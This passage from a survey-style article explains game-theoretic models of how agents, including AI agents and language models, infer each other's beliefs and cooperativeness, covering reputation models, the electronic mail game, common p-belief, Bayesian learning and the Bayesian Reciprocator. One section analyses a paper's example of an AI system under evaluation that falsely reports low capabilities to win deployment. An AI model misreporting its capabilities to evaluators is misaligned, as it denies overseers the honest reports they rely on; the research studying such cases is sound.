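Suppose a selfish first mover is unsure of its partner's type and thinks the partner will return its cooperation with probability 0.6. It expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the second mover knows the first mover's estimate, cooperating is worth 2.56 to it and defecting 2.44, so both cooperate. If the second mover wrongly thinks the first mover was certain its cooperation would be returned, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so the second mover defects and the first mover gets 0. This mistake alone changes the outcome, since the payoffs, the types and the first mover's belief are the same in both cases.

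The second mover does not need to know the exact figure. If it knows that the first mover is selfish, it can infer that *r* was at least one half, since the first mover would otherwise have defected. Any estimate between 0.5 and 0.75 then leads it to cooperate. This range is narrower for less sensitive agents, such as 0.5 to 0.57 at a sensitivity of 0.7. At a sensitivity of 1 or more, the second mover cooperates whatever it thinks the first mover expected.

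The error does harm here because confident trust counts as less kind in the model. The same error would help a guilt-prone second mover. With a guilt sensitivity of 0.8, it defects if it thinks the first mover put the probability of cooperation at 0.6, and cooperates if it thinks the first mover was certain of cooperation. An agent with a fixed preference for mutual cooperation would ignore *r*.

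### Doubts that keep selfish agents cooperating

Less knowledge at higher levels can also support cooperation. In the basic 1982 model, one player thinks its partner might be able to play only tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues also describe cases in which both players know that the partner is selfish, and cooperate anyway. They call the players Row and Column, and the doubt is about Row. Their simpler case has three possible states:

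- In state 1, Row is a tit-for-tat player, and Column does not know whether it is.
- In state 2, Row is selfish, and Column does not know whether it is.
- In state 3, Row is selfish, and Column knows it.

Row knows its own type but cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Suppose, for illustration, that the three states have probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and that the true state is 3. Row then gives state 2 a probability of 0.09/0.99, or 1 in 11. In that state, Column would think there was a 1 in 10 chance that Row was a tit-for-tat player. If the game is long enough, the possibility that Column is unsure is enough reason for Row to play tit-for-tat. Column knows that Row is not a tit-for-tat player but acts as if it were unsure, because Row will keep cooperating only while it thinks Column might be. Both therefore cooperate until near the end.

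The other case adds a state 4, in which Row is selfish, Column knows this, and Row knows that Column knows. Row can tell this state from the others, but Column cannot tell it from state 3, so Column is not sure that Row knows. Column goes on pretending to be fooled because the state might be 3, where Row hopes to pass for a tit-for-tat player. Row knows that this is a pretence and goes along with it, because Column may not realise that Row has noticed.

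Kreps and colleagues say that one could continue like this forever, adding a level of knowledge each time, and that cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as it is not common knowledge that Row is not a tit-for-tat player. They do not give a full proof or any bounds on how many rounds each extra level would require.

Doubt about when the game will end can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that selfish players can cooperate even if they always know the number of rounds, *T*, to within one. With probability 1 − ε, each player knows *T* exactly, knows that the other knows it, and so on, up to about ε*T* levels. With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.01, that is about ten levels. Backward induction fails because the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge stops there.

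### A doubt that destroys coordination

Rubinstein's well-known *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives an example in which a lack of common knowledge has the opposite effect. Two players each choose A or B in one of two games. In game *a*, which is more likely, each gets *M* if both choose A. In game *b*, each gets *M* if both choose B. In either game, a player who chooses B alone loses *L*, which is more than *M*. All other payoffs are 0.

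Only player 1 learns which game they are in. If it is *b*, player 1's computer automatically sends a message. Player 2's computer confirms receipt, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

Suppose player 1 chooses A in game *a*, where B can never do better. If player 2 has received no message, either the game is *a* or the first message was lost. Game *a* is more likely, so player 2 chooses A.

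Suppose player 1 has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, which had probability ε, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, and player 2 chooses A if the message was lost. Choosing B would therefore lose *L* more than half the time and gain *M* less than half the time. So player 1 chooses A, even though it knows that the game is *b*.

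Player 2 can apply the same reasoning if it has sent one reply and heard nothing more, and so on for any number of messages. Even after a hundred confirmations, both players choose A and get nothing. If game *b* were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a sharp discontinuity, because no finite number of levels of knowledge has nearly the same effect as common knowledge.

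People probably do not reason this way. Rubinstein ran no experiment, but *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) tested people in a related coordination game. Participants tried to coordinate as soon as they had some shared knowledge, and treated a moderate number of levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge. This could hurt them in games where the missing levels matter.

In both the electronic mail game and the 1982 extension, each player is unsure whether the state is the true one or a neighbouring one, and a chain of such doubts leads back to a state where one player's behaviour is fixed. In the electronic mail game, that player chooses A, and the doubts lead players to choose A in every state along the chain. In the 1982 extension, that player plays tit-for-tat, which gives players a reason to cooperate in other states too. Common knowledge would therefore make the good outcome possible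 in game *b*, but would leave only mutual defection in a dilemma of known length.

The doubts also differ in size. In the electronic mail game, the choice of A carries over from each message count to the next because each player thinks the other is more likely than not to be one message behind. In the repeated dilemma, a much smaller probability is enough to make cooperating worthwhile, because a player risks a loss in one round for the chance of many rounds of mutual cooperation.

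### Common p-belief

Agents that communicate over an unreliable channel can never reach exact common knowledge by exchanging confirmations. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, that is often sufficient. An agent *p*-believes a fact if it gives the fact a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if both agents *p*-believe it, both *p*-believe that both *p*-believe it, and so on.

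To establish common *p*-belief without checking the levels one by one, it is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes both agents *p*-believe the fact and *p*-believe that the event has happened. Suppose a referee announces a fact to two agents, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of hearing it. When both have heard it, each is sure of the fact and 95 percent sure that the other heard it too, so the fact is common 0.95-belief. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, "the game is *b*" is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, because each player thinks that the other is probably one message behind.

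How high *p* must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the dilemma is simultaneous, and some agents get a bonus α when both cooperate, as in Holdahl and Wu's model. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, such an agent wants to cooperate if its partner will do so with probability at least 1/α. By Morris's result, two such agents can cooperate in equilibrium when it is common *p*-belief that both get the bonus, with *p* = 1/α. A *p* of 0.25 is therefore enough when the bonus is 4, but *p* must be 0.8 when the bonus is 1.25.

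More information about a game can reduce common *p*-belief and make it harder for players to coordinate. Suppose the players in Rubinstein's game knew only that game *b* had a probability of 0.99, and could not send messages. Both choosing B would then be an equilibrium. If player 1 instead learns which game it is and the computers exchange messages, each with less than a 1 percent chance of being lost, Rubinstein's argument applies and both players choose A.

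Morris also shows that a fact can fail to be common *p*-belief, even for a *p* of 0.501, when agent 1 is 99.9 percent sure of it, 99.9 percent sure that agent 2 is 99.9 percent sure of it, and so on through every level, and the same is true of agent 2. This can happen because an agent who is nearly sure of each of many things may not be nearly sure of all of them together. But Morris's construction for these numbers has about 5 × 10^13213 states. He proves only that such a case requires at least nine states, so it is unclear whether it would arise in a realistic setting.

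### Unknown patience

Selfish agents in an endlessly repeated game cooperate only if they care enough about future rounds. An agent's discount factor, λ, is the weight it gives to the next round relative to the current one. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) studies when two players can cooperate without knowing each other's discount factors. The players move simultaneously in each round, and each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player either always defects, or cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. If the discount factors are common knowledge, both players can cooperate when each factor is at least 1/3.

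If they are unknown, each player must think it likely enough that the other is patient. It must also think it likely enough that the other thinks this about it, and so on without end. Maor and Solan show that a few conditions capture the whole list. If the partner is cooperating, a player gains (3λ − 1)/(1 − λ) by cooperating instead of defecting. If the partner is defecting, it loses 1. A player with a discount factor of at least 1/3 should therefore cooperate if it gives the partner's cooperation a probability of at least

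(1 − λ)/(2λ),

and defect if it gives a lower one. The required probability is 1 when λ is 1/3, falls to 1/2 when λ is 1/2, and is only 1/6 when λ is 3/4. Maor and Solan therefore generalise common *p*-belief so that the required confidence depends on each player's patience. Maor's thesis of the same title (2010) adds that the conditions hold whether or not the players share a prior.

Accurate beliefs about other agents' beliefs do not always determine what the players will do. Suppose each player's discount factor is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, independently of the other's, and both players know this. In one equilibrium, players with a discount factor of 1/2 or 3/4 cooperate. In another, only players with 3/4 do. A player with 1/2 then defects, because the other player has a one in three chance of cooperating and it needs that chance to be one in two. The players have the same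 prior in both equilibria but expect each other to act differently.

Even very precise knowledge of the partner's patience may not be enough. Suppose each player knows that the other's discount factor is within a tiny distance ε of its own, and thinks it equally likely to be higher or lower. A player exactly at the cutoff for cooperating would then see a one in two chance that its partner is below the cutoff and will defect. Cooperating at those odds requires a discount factor of at least 1/2, so the cutoff rises from 1/3 to 1/2 however small ε is. Two players with discount factors of 0.4 who know each other's to within 0.001 will not start out cooperating, even though both know that both discount factors are above 1/3, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through 66 levels.

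Cooperation is more robust when the players are usually exactly right. If the true discount factors are common *p*-belief most of the time, for a *p* close to 1, players can cooperate in nearly all the cases where common knowledge would let them, and no player could gain more than a little by deviating. A small chance of a large mistake therefore harms cooperation less here than a tiny imprecision that is always present. Players can also sometimes remove doubt with their early moves. In one of Maor and Solan's examples, a patient player cooperates alone in the first round to show its patience, and both cooperate afterwards.

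### When agents don't know how much they are trusted

*Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) starts from the question of whether optimists who do not know each other's beliefs cooperate more than pessimists who do. In its simultaneous dilemma, honest players always cooperate, while strategic players choose whether to. A player's trust is the probability it assigns to its partner being honest. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and exploiting a cooperator gives *b*. A player who cooperates alone loses an amount known only to that player, between 0 and some maximum. Exploiting an honest partner also carries a moral cost *m*, high enough that a strategic player would rather cooperate with a partner it knew to be honest.

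Their formal comparison holds trust fixed. In the first case, both players have the same trust, and this is common knowledge. In the second, each knows only its own trust. The table gives the share of strategic players who cooperate, calculated from the paper's equations with *b* = 2, *m* = 1.5, and the private cost spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second case, the partner's trust is also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

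| Trust | Partner's trust is known | Partner's trust is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 73% | 88% |

Not knowing a partner's level of trust makes a player cooperate less when that trust is low and more when it is high. With these payoffs, defecting gains a player 1 against a strategic partner that cooperates and less than 1 against one that defects, so the more a player expects a strategic partner to cooperate, the more tempting it is to defect. A player that knows its partner has little trust expects a strategic partner to defect, so it has less to gain from defecting. A player that does not know expects average behavior, with 42 percent of strategic players cooperating, and is more tempted to defect. When trust is high, a player that knows this expects more cooperation than average and is more tempted to defect than one that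 does not know.

The answer to the opening question therefore depends on how optimistic the optimists are. In this example, players with a trust of 0.45 never cooperate if they do not know each other's beliefs, while players with a trust of 0.3 cooperate 11 percent of the time if they do. But optimists with a trust of 0.6 cooperate more than players with a known trust of 0.5. Averaged over all levels of trust, strategic players cooperate 47 percent of the time when beliefs are known and 42 percent when they are not. Lukyanov and Li find that average cooperation can instead be higher when beliefs are not known, if the moral cost is not too large.

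They also consider a pessimist and an optimist who know each other's beliefs. If the optimist becomes more trusting, it cooperates more, and the pessimist responds by cooperating less, because it now has more to gain from defecting.

### Agents that disagree about which game they are playing

All of these models assume that the players share a picture of the game, even if they are unsure of each other's types. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph that shows how chance events and agents' decisions affect each other and the agents' payoffs. In the paper's version, each agent has its own diagram of the game and its own beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, and these can be inconsistent.

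In one example, an AI system is under evaluation. It has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it can report either level. It gets 1 if a human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see the system's true capabilities and wants to know whether it is honest. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one −5, and not deploying 0. But the system thinks the human sees only its report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. It also thinks all this is common knowledge.

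The system therefore reports low capabilities whatever the truth is. When its capabilities are high, the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy the system, although an honest report would have led to deployment. No shared prior could produce these beliefs, because the system assigns zero probability to the game it is in. Foxabbott and colleagues, citing a textbook by Michael Maschler, Eilon Solan and Shmuel Zamir, say that beliefs derived from a shared prior are a vanishingly small part of all the beliefs agents could have.

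These games always have a Nash equilibrium if they are finite and the agents remember what they have seen and done, but the equilibrium can make strange predictions. In one equilibrium of the example, the human's strategy is to act randomly in the game the system imagines. This doesn't lower the human's payoff, because the human knows this game is not the real one. But the system thinks the human is playing that game and is rational, so it has no reason to expect random behavior.

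Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth and work upwards. At the deepest level, the system believes that the human expects honest reports. In this imagined game, the human's best response is to deploy only after a report of low capabilities, so the system's best response is always to report low capabilities. The real human predicts this, compares the report with the truth, and deploys only if they match. Each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, even though the system's are wrong.

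This method needs neither a shared prior nor correct beliefs, but its predictions depend on what it assumes at the deepest level. Suppose the system believed instead that the human expected it always to report low capabilities. In the imagined game, the human would learn nothing from such a report, and deploying would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. One best response for the human would be to deploy the system whatever it reported, so the system would have no reason to hide its capabilities.

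## Can agents learn each other's types by playing?

Most of the models described so far assume that agents predict each other's strategies correctly. Agents that meet repeatedly might learn to do so by watching each other and updating their beliefs. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that in an endlessly repeated game, agents' predictions become accurate and their behavior approaches that of a Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. Each agent must play a best response to its beliefs, and its prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it does not rule out what the other agents will actually do.

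Each agent knows its own payoffs but doesn't have to know anyone else's. Its prior covers whole strategies, which specify what the other agent does after every possible history. So a partner that learns and changes its behavior is still following a single strategy, which the agent can try to learn.

### Three candidate strategies

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the sequential dilemma with the same partner and always moves first. It thinks the partner may follow any of three strategies, all of which answer defection with defection. A reciprocal partner always answers cooperation with cooperation, an unreliable one does so at random half the time, and an exploitative one never does. The agent assigns these strategies probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

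If the agent cooperates and the partner returns it, the partner can't be exploitative. The other two strategies are now equally likely, with weights of 0.2 × 1 and 0.4 × 1/2, so the probability that the partner is reciprocal rises to 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after a second returned cooperation, 4/5 after a third and 0.998 after ten.

The agent has to decide whether to start cooperating. In round one, it expects the partner to return cooperation with probability 0.4, so cooperating earns 0.8 and defecting earns 1. But if the partner is reciprocal, cooperating also earns the agent an extra 1 in every later round. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, the expected gain from later rounds is 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ), which makes up for the initial loss of 0.2 when δ is at least 1/2.

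Returning cooperation can also be a best response. If the agent stops cooperating the first time its partner exploits it, a selfish partner that exploits it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, while one that reciprocates gets 2 in every round. Reciprocating is better if the partner's δ is also above 1/2. Two patient, selfish agents can therefore learn to cooperate indefinitely.

### Why the predictions become accurate

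If an agent's prior gives its partner's true strategy a positive probability *w* (a "grain of truth"), its total prediction error is limited. The agent then gives any sequence of the partner's moves at least *w* times the probability that the true strategy gives it. Bad predictions lower the ratio of these two probabilities, which can't fall below *w*, so the agent can't keep making them. The expected sum of the squared errors in its round-by-round probabilities is at most ½ ln(1/*w*). With *w* = 0.1, that is 1.15, so its probability for the partner's next move will be wrong by more than 0.1 in at most 115 rounds on average. That is reassuring in an endless game, but many agents will interact for far fewer rounds.

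Without a grain of truth, the errors can last forever. Suppose the partner in the example actually returns cooperation 90 percent of the time, at random. Once the agent has seen the partner both cooperate and defect, it will rule out every strategy it considered except the unreliable one. It will then put the chance of cooperation at one half, however much evidence it collects.

An agent may correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about how its partner would respond to moves that nobody makes. To get from accurate predictions to equilibrium, Kalai and Lehrer therefore constructed another set of strategies that follows nearly the same path but makes those untested beliefs true. The agents' actual play thus resembles play in an approximate equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy.

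The result has limits even when its conditions hold. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) showed that play may stay far from every exact equilibrium. *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* (Sandroni and Werlang) showed that the same condition does not guarantee even approximate equilibrium in long games with a fixed end, such as those in the 1982 reputation models.

### Accurate predictions without cooperation

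Suppose the agent in the example has a δ below 1/2. It defects in round one, and the partner defects in reply. All three candidate strategies would produce this reply, so the agent learns nothing and defects again in every later round. Its predictions are always correct, but if the partner is reciprocal, both get 1 in each round when they could have had 2, and the agent never finds out.

This outcome is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The agent's prior contains the true strategy, and endless mutual defection is the path of a Nash equilibrium. The agent is wrong only about what would happen if it cooperated.

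Pessimism can have the same effect on a patient agent. For an agent that assigns the three strategies probabilities of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.59, cooperating once is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.983.

Agents may not learn each other's types even if they cooperate. While many rounds remain, selfish and reciprocal partners can make the same moves, so observing those moves doesn't change the relative probability of the two types.

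### Nachbar's objection

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not explain why a prior would contain a grain of truth. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many games, playing a best response conflicts with allowing for any strategy that a partner could reasonably use, which is the kind of caution one might expect to give a prior its grain of truth.

In one of Nachbar's examples, two agents each choose H or T in every round. They get 1 each if their choices match and −1 each if they don't. Each thinks the other either always plays H, always plays T, or tosses a fair coin every round. A best response is to open with one of the moves and then play the other's first move in every later round.

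Suppose one agent opens with H and the other with T. Both then switch, so they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other play both moves and concludes that the other is tossing a coin. Neither move then looks better, so both agents may keep playing what they are playing. If they do, they fail to match in every later round. Each agent's prior covered three strategies, but its best response to that prior was a fourth, which the other agent had ruled out.

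Adding the fourth strategy to both priors doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. Nachbar argues more generally that for any deterministic strategy an agent uses in these games, its partner could follow a strategy that makes the agent's choice wrong in every round. A set of strategies that includes simple variants of its members will contain both the agent's strategy and the damaging one. An agent that could learn to predict the damaging strategy would eventually abandon its original strategy, so the original was not a best response.

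If the players are sufficiently impatient, the theorem applies to any game where neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. In some games, it applies however patient the players are, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they don't.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover selfish agents in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant in each round. It can cover agents that value reciprocity, such as Holdahl and Wu's conditional cooperators with a bonus above 1, because neither action is dominant for them.

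### Learning only what rational play requires

Nachbar required agents to be able to learn any path that the strategies in the set could produce. Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that agents need to predict only the path that their own optimal play produces.

In Norman's main example, the two players get 2 each if the first plays H and the second plays T, 1 each if they do the reverse, and nothing if they match. If the first player always plays H, the damaging reply is to always play H too, but then the second player also gets nothing. A second player that predicted correctly and chose well would never reply this way, so the first player does not need to be able to learn this reply. In matching pennies, the damaging reply is also profitable for the second player, so the conflict remains, at least for impatient players.

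Norman proves that play approaches an approximate equilibrium if each agent's strategy stays nearly optimal given its beliefs and each agent learns to predict the resulting path of play. In some coordination games, agents can meet these conditions with a uniform prior over all strategies that depend on only a fixed number of past rounds, as long as the agents know that number.

Norman also describes a 2000 result by Alvaro Sandroni about "principled players", who believe that their partners reciprocate strictly. In coordination games with one outcome that is best for both, this belief can make it optimal to cooperate in every round. Each player then sees the other cooperate, which confirms their optimistic prior and makes them confident that the cooperation will continue. A pessimistic prior about a reciprocal partner can also confirm itself, because the player defects and the partner reciprocates.

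### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) tried to construct a set of strategies that avoids Nachbar's conflict. The set contains every strategy a computer could carry out, and best responses to priors over the set itself. Ordinary programs can't compute all of these best responses, because they would have to predict other programs that are predicting them.

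The strategies in this set can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as a false prediction. These random answers also keep Nachbar's theorem from applying to the set, because the theorem assumes that a set containing a randomising strategy also contains a deterministic version of it.

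In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied a proof. Agents with priors over this set converge to an approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game. If the agents don't know the game, they can still converge by Thompson sampling, in which each agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

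No real agent could follow these strategies exactly. They are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them more and more closely but can't compute how close its approximation is. The construction proves that agents could hold rich, consistent beliefs about each other's reasoning, but the agents might still converge to mutual defection.

### Language models that sample a hypothesis

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this theory to language models. In experiments, these models do not reliably choose the best action given the beliefs they state, so Kang assumes that an agent samples one hypothesis about its partner's strategy from its current beliefs, then plays a best response to it, taking future rounds into account.

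If payoffs run from 0 to 1, sampling lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two separate draws would give different hypotheses. For an agent that is 90 percent sure of one hypothesis and gives the rest to another, this probability is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

To ensure that the agent does become certain, Kang assumes that it considers a finite set of possible strategies for its partner, including the true one. Every strategy in the set must give every move at least some small probability, and the wrong ones must keep making predictions that differ detectably from the true one's along the actual path of play. Following Norman, Kang also excludes games like matching pennies. Under these assumptions, play almost surely ends up close to the path of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays there. The theorem does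 not limit how long this takes.

These assumptions are hard to meet when both agents use the procedure. Each agent's true strategy is then a learning process, and the other agent's menu has to include it, but the menu Kang has in mind consists of strategy templates. In addition, an agent that becomes certain almost never makes moves that are not best responses, so its strategy no longer gives every move a minimum probability. Kang suggests adding small random errors to the hypotheses. If the agents made these errors too, that could restore the minimum, but they would then play slightly less well than the theorem requires.

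Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight reasoning model, play 200 rounds of each of five games, and repeated each match 20 times. One version of the model chose its moves directly, a second predicted its partner's next move and then responded to it, and a third used the sampling procedure.

The first experiment measured how often play in rounds 161 to 180 matched any of the equilibria that Kang had listed for the game. In the second, the prompt described one cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to "strongly expect" its partner to follow it. Only play that matched that equilibrium counted. The version that chose directly scored zero in all five games in the second experiment, so the table omits that column.

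| Game | Any equilibrium: direct | Any equilibrium: predict next move | Any equilibrium: sampling | Cooperative equilibrium: predict next move | Cooperative equilibrium: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes (coordinating despite different preferences) | 60.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Promotions (two firms taking turns to run them) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
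| Samaritan (helping someone who may then stop working) | 64.5% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% |
| Lemons (selling goods of uncertain quality) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% |

The first experiment reveals little about cooperation, because mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counted as a success. Kang acknowledges this and does not report how often the agents cooperated. In the second experiment, the sampling agents cooperated, but the prompt had given them an optimistic belief that they would otherwise have had to form themselves. The result suggests that such agents can sustain cooperation when both expect it, but leaves open whether they would reach it from a neutral or pessimistic start.

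The perfect score for predicting the next move in the prisoner's dilemma is puzzling. In Kang's version, a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, so an agent that expected cooperation and considered only the current round would defect. Within a single round, this contradicts Kang's suggestion that mutual cooperation is consistent with best responses under optimistic beliefs. The model must have been doing something other than maximizing its payoff in the current round, perhaps taking later rounds into account or following a trained tendency to cooperate.

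In a third experiment, the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations. A single observation would reverse the order of the two closest payoffs about one time in four. The sampling agents followed the cooperative equilibrium 71.2 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and between 71.0 and 98.0 percent of the time in the other games. Agents that only predicted the next move never followed it in any of the five games. The sampling agents had a grain of truth about payoffs by design, because Kang had included the true payoffs among the possibilities they considered.

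### Agents from different developers

Kang's agents were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. Agents from different developers may have less compatible expectations. The online post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* examines this problem by treating each developer's choice of agent as a move in a larger game.

That game has many equilibria. Two teams could each train a population of agents until its behavior was stable and fair by that team's standard, but the two populations would probably settle on different equilibria. In one of the post's examples, taking turns gives the two players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. One team might consider that fair, while another might prefer equal payoffs, which require twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. If agents trained on these two standards met, each could punish the other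 for behavior that the other's developer considered fair.

The agents might also start from different priors. In the post's main example, one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks the probability of commitment is at least 0.4. If the threatener believes the target's estimate is 0.5, it expects the target to give in, so it commits itself. If the target's estimate is instead 0.3, it refuses, and the threatener carries out a threat that leaves both worse off. If they had shared a prior and both known it, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

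Learning by playing may come too late to prevent harm, because the first serious threat could cause it. It can also fail in an ordinary repeated dilemma. If an agent defects permanently after a single defection, a partner that misjudges it and defects at the start cannot use what it learns.

The post proposes that developers agree in advance on how their agents will form beliefs in high-stakes encounters. They could agree on a rule for choosing the estimate that best fits the evidence both agents have seen. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would not work, because the target of a threat would gain by understating how credible it found the threat.

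One commenter objected that developers able to coordinate so closely could deploy a single agent, or ensure their agents knew exactly whom they faced. Another replied that agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate, because they may meet in far more situations than their developers could settle in advance.

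## How can an AI agent be built or trained to infer a partner's cooperativeness?

A developer can build the inference into the agent by giving it a list of things that partners might value and a rule for updating the probability of each. Alternatively, the developer can train a neural network against so many different partners that it has to learn to tell them apart.

### An agent that values partners like itself

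Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, took the first approach. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, maximises

its own payoff + *b* × its partner's payoff,

where *b* is the probability it gives to the partner having this same utility function. When *b* is close to 1, the agent cares about the partner's payoff as much as its own. When *b* is close to 0, it is selfish.

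Like Levine's agents, this agent reciprocates only because its partner's moves are evidence of the partner's type. In the sequential dilemma, it cooperates if *b* is above one half.

### One update by hand

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the inference with a game in which a player can keep what it has or give up 1 so that the other player gains 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if *b* is above 1/3. It starts with *b* = 0.5, a value the researchers chose to encourage early cooperation. Suppose it splits the remaining probability equally between an altruist, which always values both payoffs equally, and a selfish type, which values only its own. Suppose also that every player makes the wrong move 5 percent of the time.

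When moving first, a selfish partner keeps with probability 0.95, while a reciprocator or an altruist keeps only by mistake, with probability 0.05. If the partner keeps, the weights are therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for a reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 for an altruist and 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375 for a selfish partner. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the third row of the table.

| What has happened | Partner is a reciprocator | Partner is an altruist | Partner is selfish |
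|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Partner gives | 0.655 | 0.328 | 0.017 |
| Partner keeps | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.864 |
| Agent keeps, then partner keeps | 0.655 | 0.017 | 0.328 |
| Agent keeps, then partner gives | 0.091 | 0.864 | 0.045 |

After seeing the partner keep, the agent values a gift of 3 at only 0.27, so it keeps too. But if the agent kept first, the same move by the partner is fairly encouraging. A reciprocator would also have kept, because it would have taken the agent for a selfish player. The partner is therefore less likely to be an altruist but still likely to be a reciprocator.

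This lets two Bayesian Reciprocators recover from a mistake. Suppose the agent keeps by accident and the partner keeps in reply. The agent's *b* is now 0.655, so it gives. That gift brings the partner's *b* from 0.091 back to exactly 0.5, and the partner gives again. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would go on keeping until one of them made another mistake.

In the last row, the partner gives even though the agent has just kept, which only an altruist would do on purpose. The agent's *b* falls to 0.091, and the agent stops giving. A Bayesian Reciprocator therefore exploits a partner it recognises as an unconditional altruist. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this kind of agent a "parochial cooperator".

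### Keeping track of the partner's beliefs

To interpret the partner's refusal, the agent had to know what the partner believed about the agent. Modelling each level of belief separately would make the number of models grow exponentially with the number of levels.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each agent assume that both players know they have seen the same moves. The agent works out what an outside observer would believe after seeing those moves and treats that as the partner's belief, so one calculation covers every level of belief. The agent does have higher-order beliefs, but because the method in effect assumes a shared prior and common knowledge of the history, it cannot represent a partner that started from a different prior or has misunderstood something.

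The assumption that other players share one's beliefs matters when players sometimes misperceive moves. In simulations where players met only once but watched each other's games, cooperation survived even when more than 20 percent of moves were mistakes, but selfish players took over when players misperceived 7.5 percent or more of what they watched. Everyone who sees a mistaken move gets the same evidence, but when some players misperceive a move, their beliefs diverge while each still assumes that the others agree.

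### Results against tit-for-tat and other strategies

The researchers tested the agent in evolutionary simulations, in which players copy types that earn more. In one set, a program generated a new game for every interaction, with random costs, benefits and numbers of options. Tit-for-tat can't play these games because no option is labeled "cooperate". In a population of ten, selfish players were most common when each pair played fewer than three games, and Bayesian Reciprocators were most common when each pair played three or more. With nine games per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves were mistakes.

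Another set used the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that the Bayesian Reciprocator could compete with established strategies. These included tit-for-tat and a version of it that sometimes forgives, as well as win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down once more than 10 percent of moves were mistakes. With it, cooperation survived at two to three times that rate, and also when cooperating brought a smaller benefit relative to what the cooperator gave up. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all conditions tested, both when players moved at the same time and when they took turns.

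However, it had a large advantage because its prior included every type in the tournament, and so had a grain of truth by construction. Its simpler rivals had no comparable information about it.

### A partner that is not on the list

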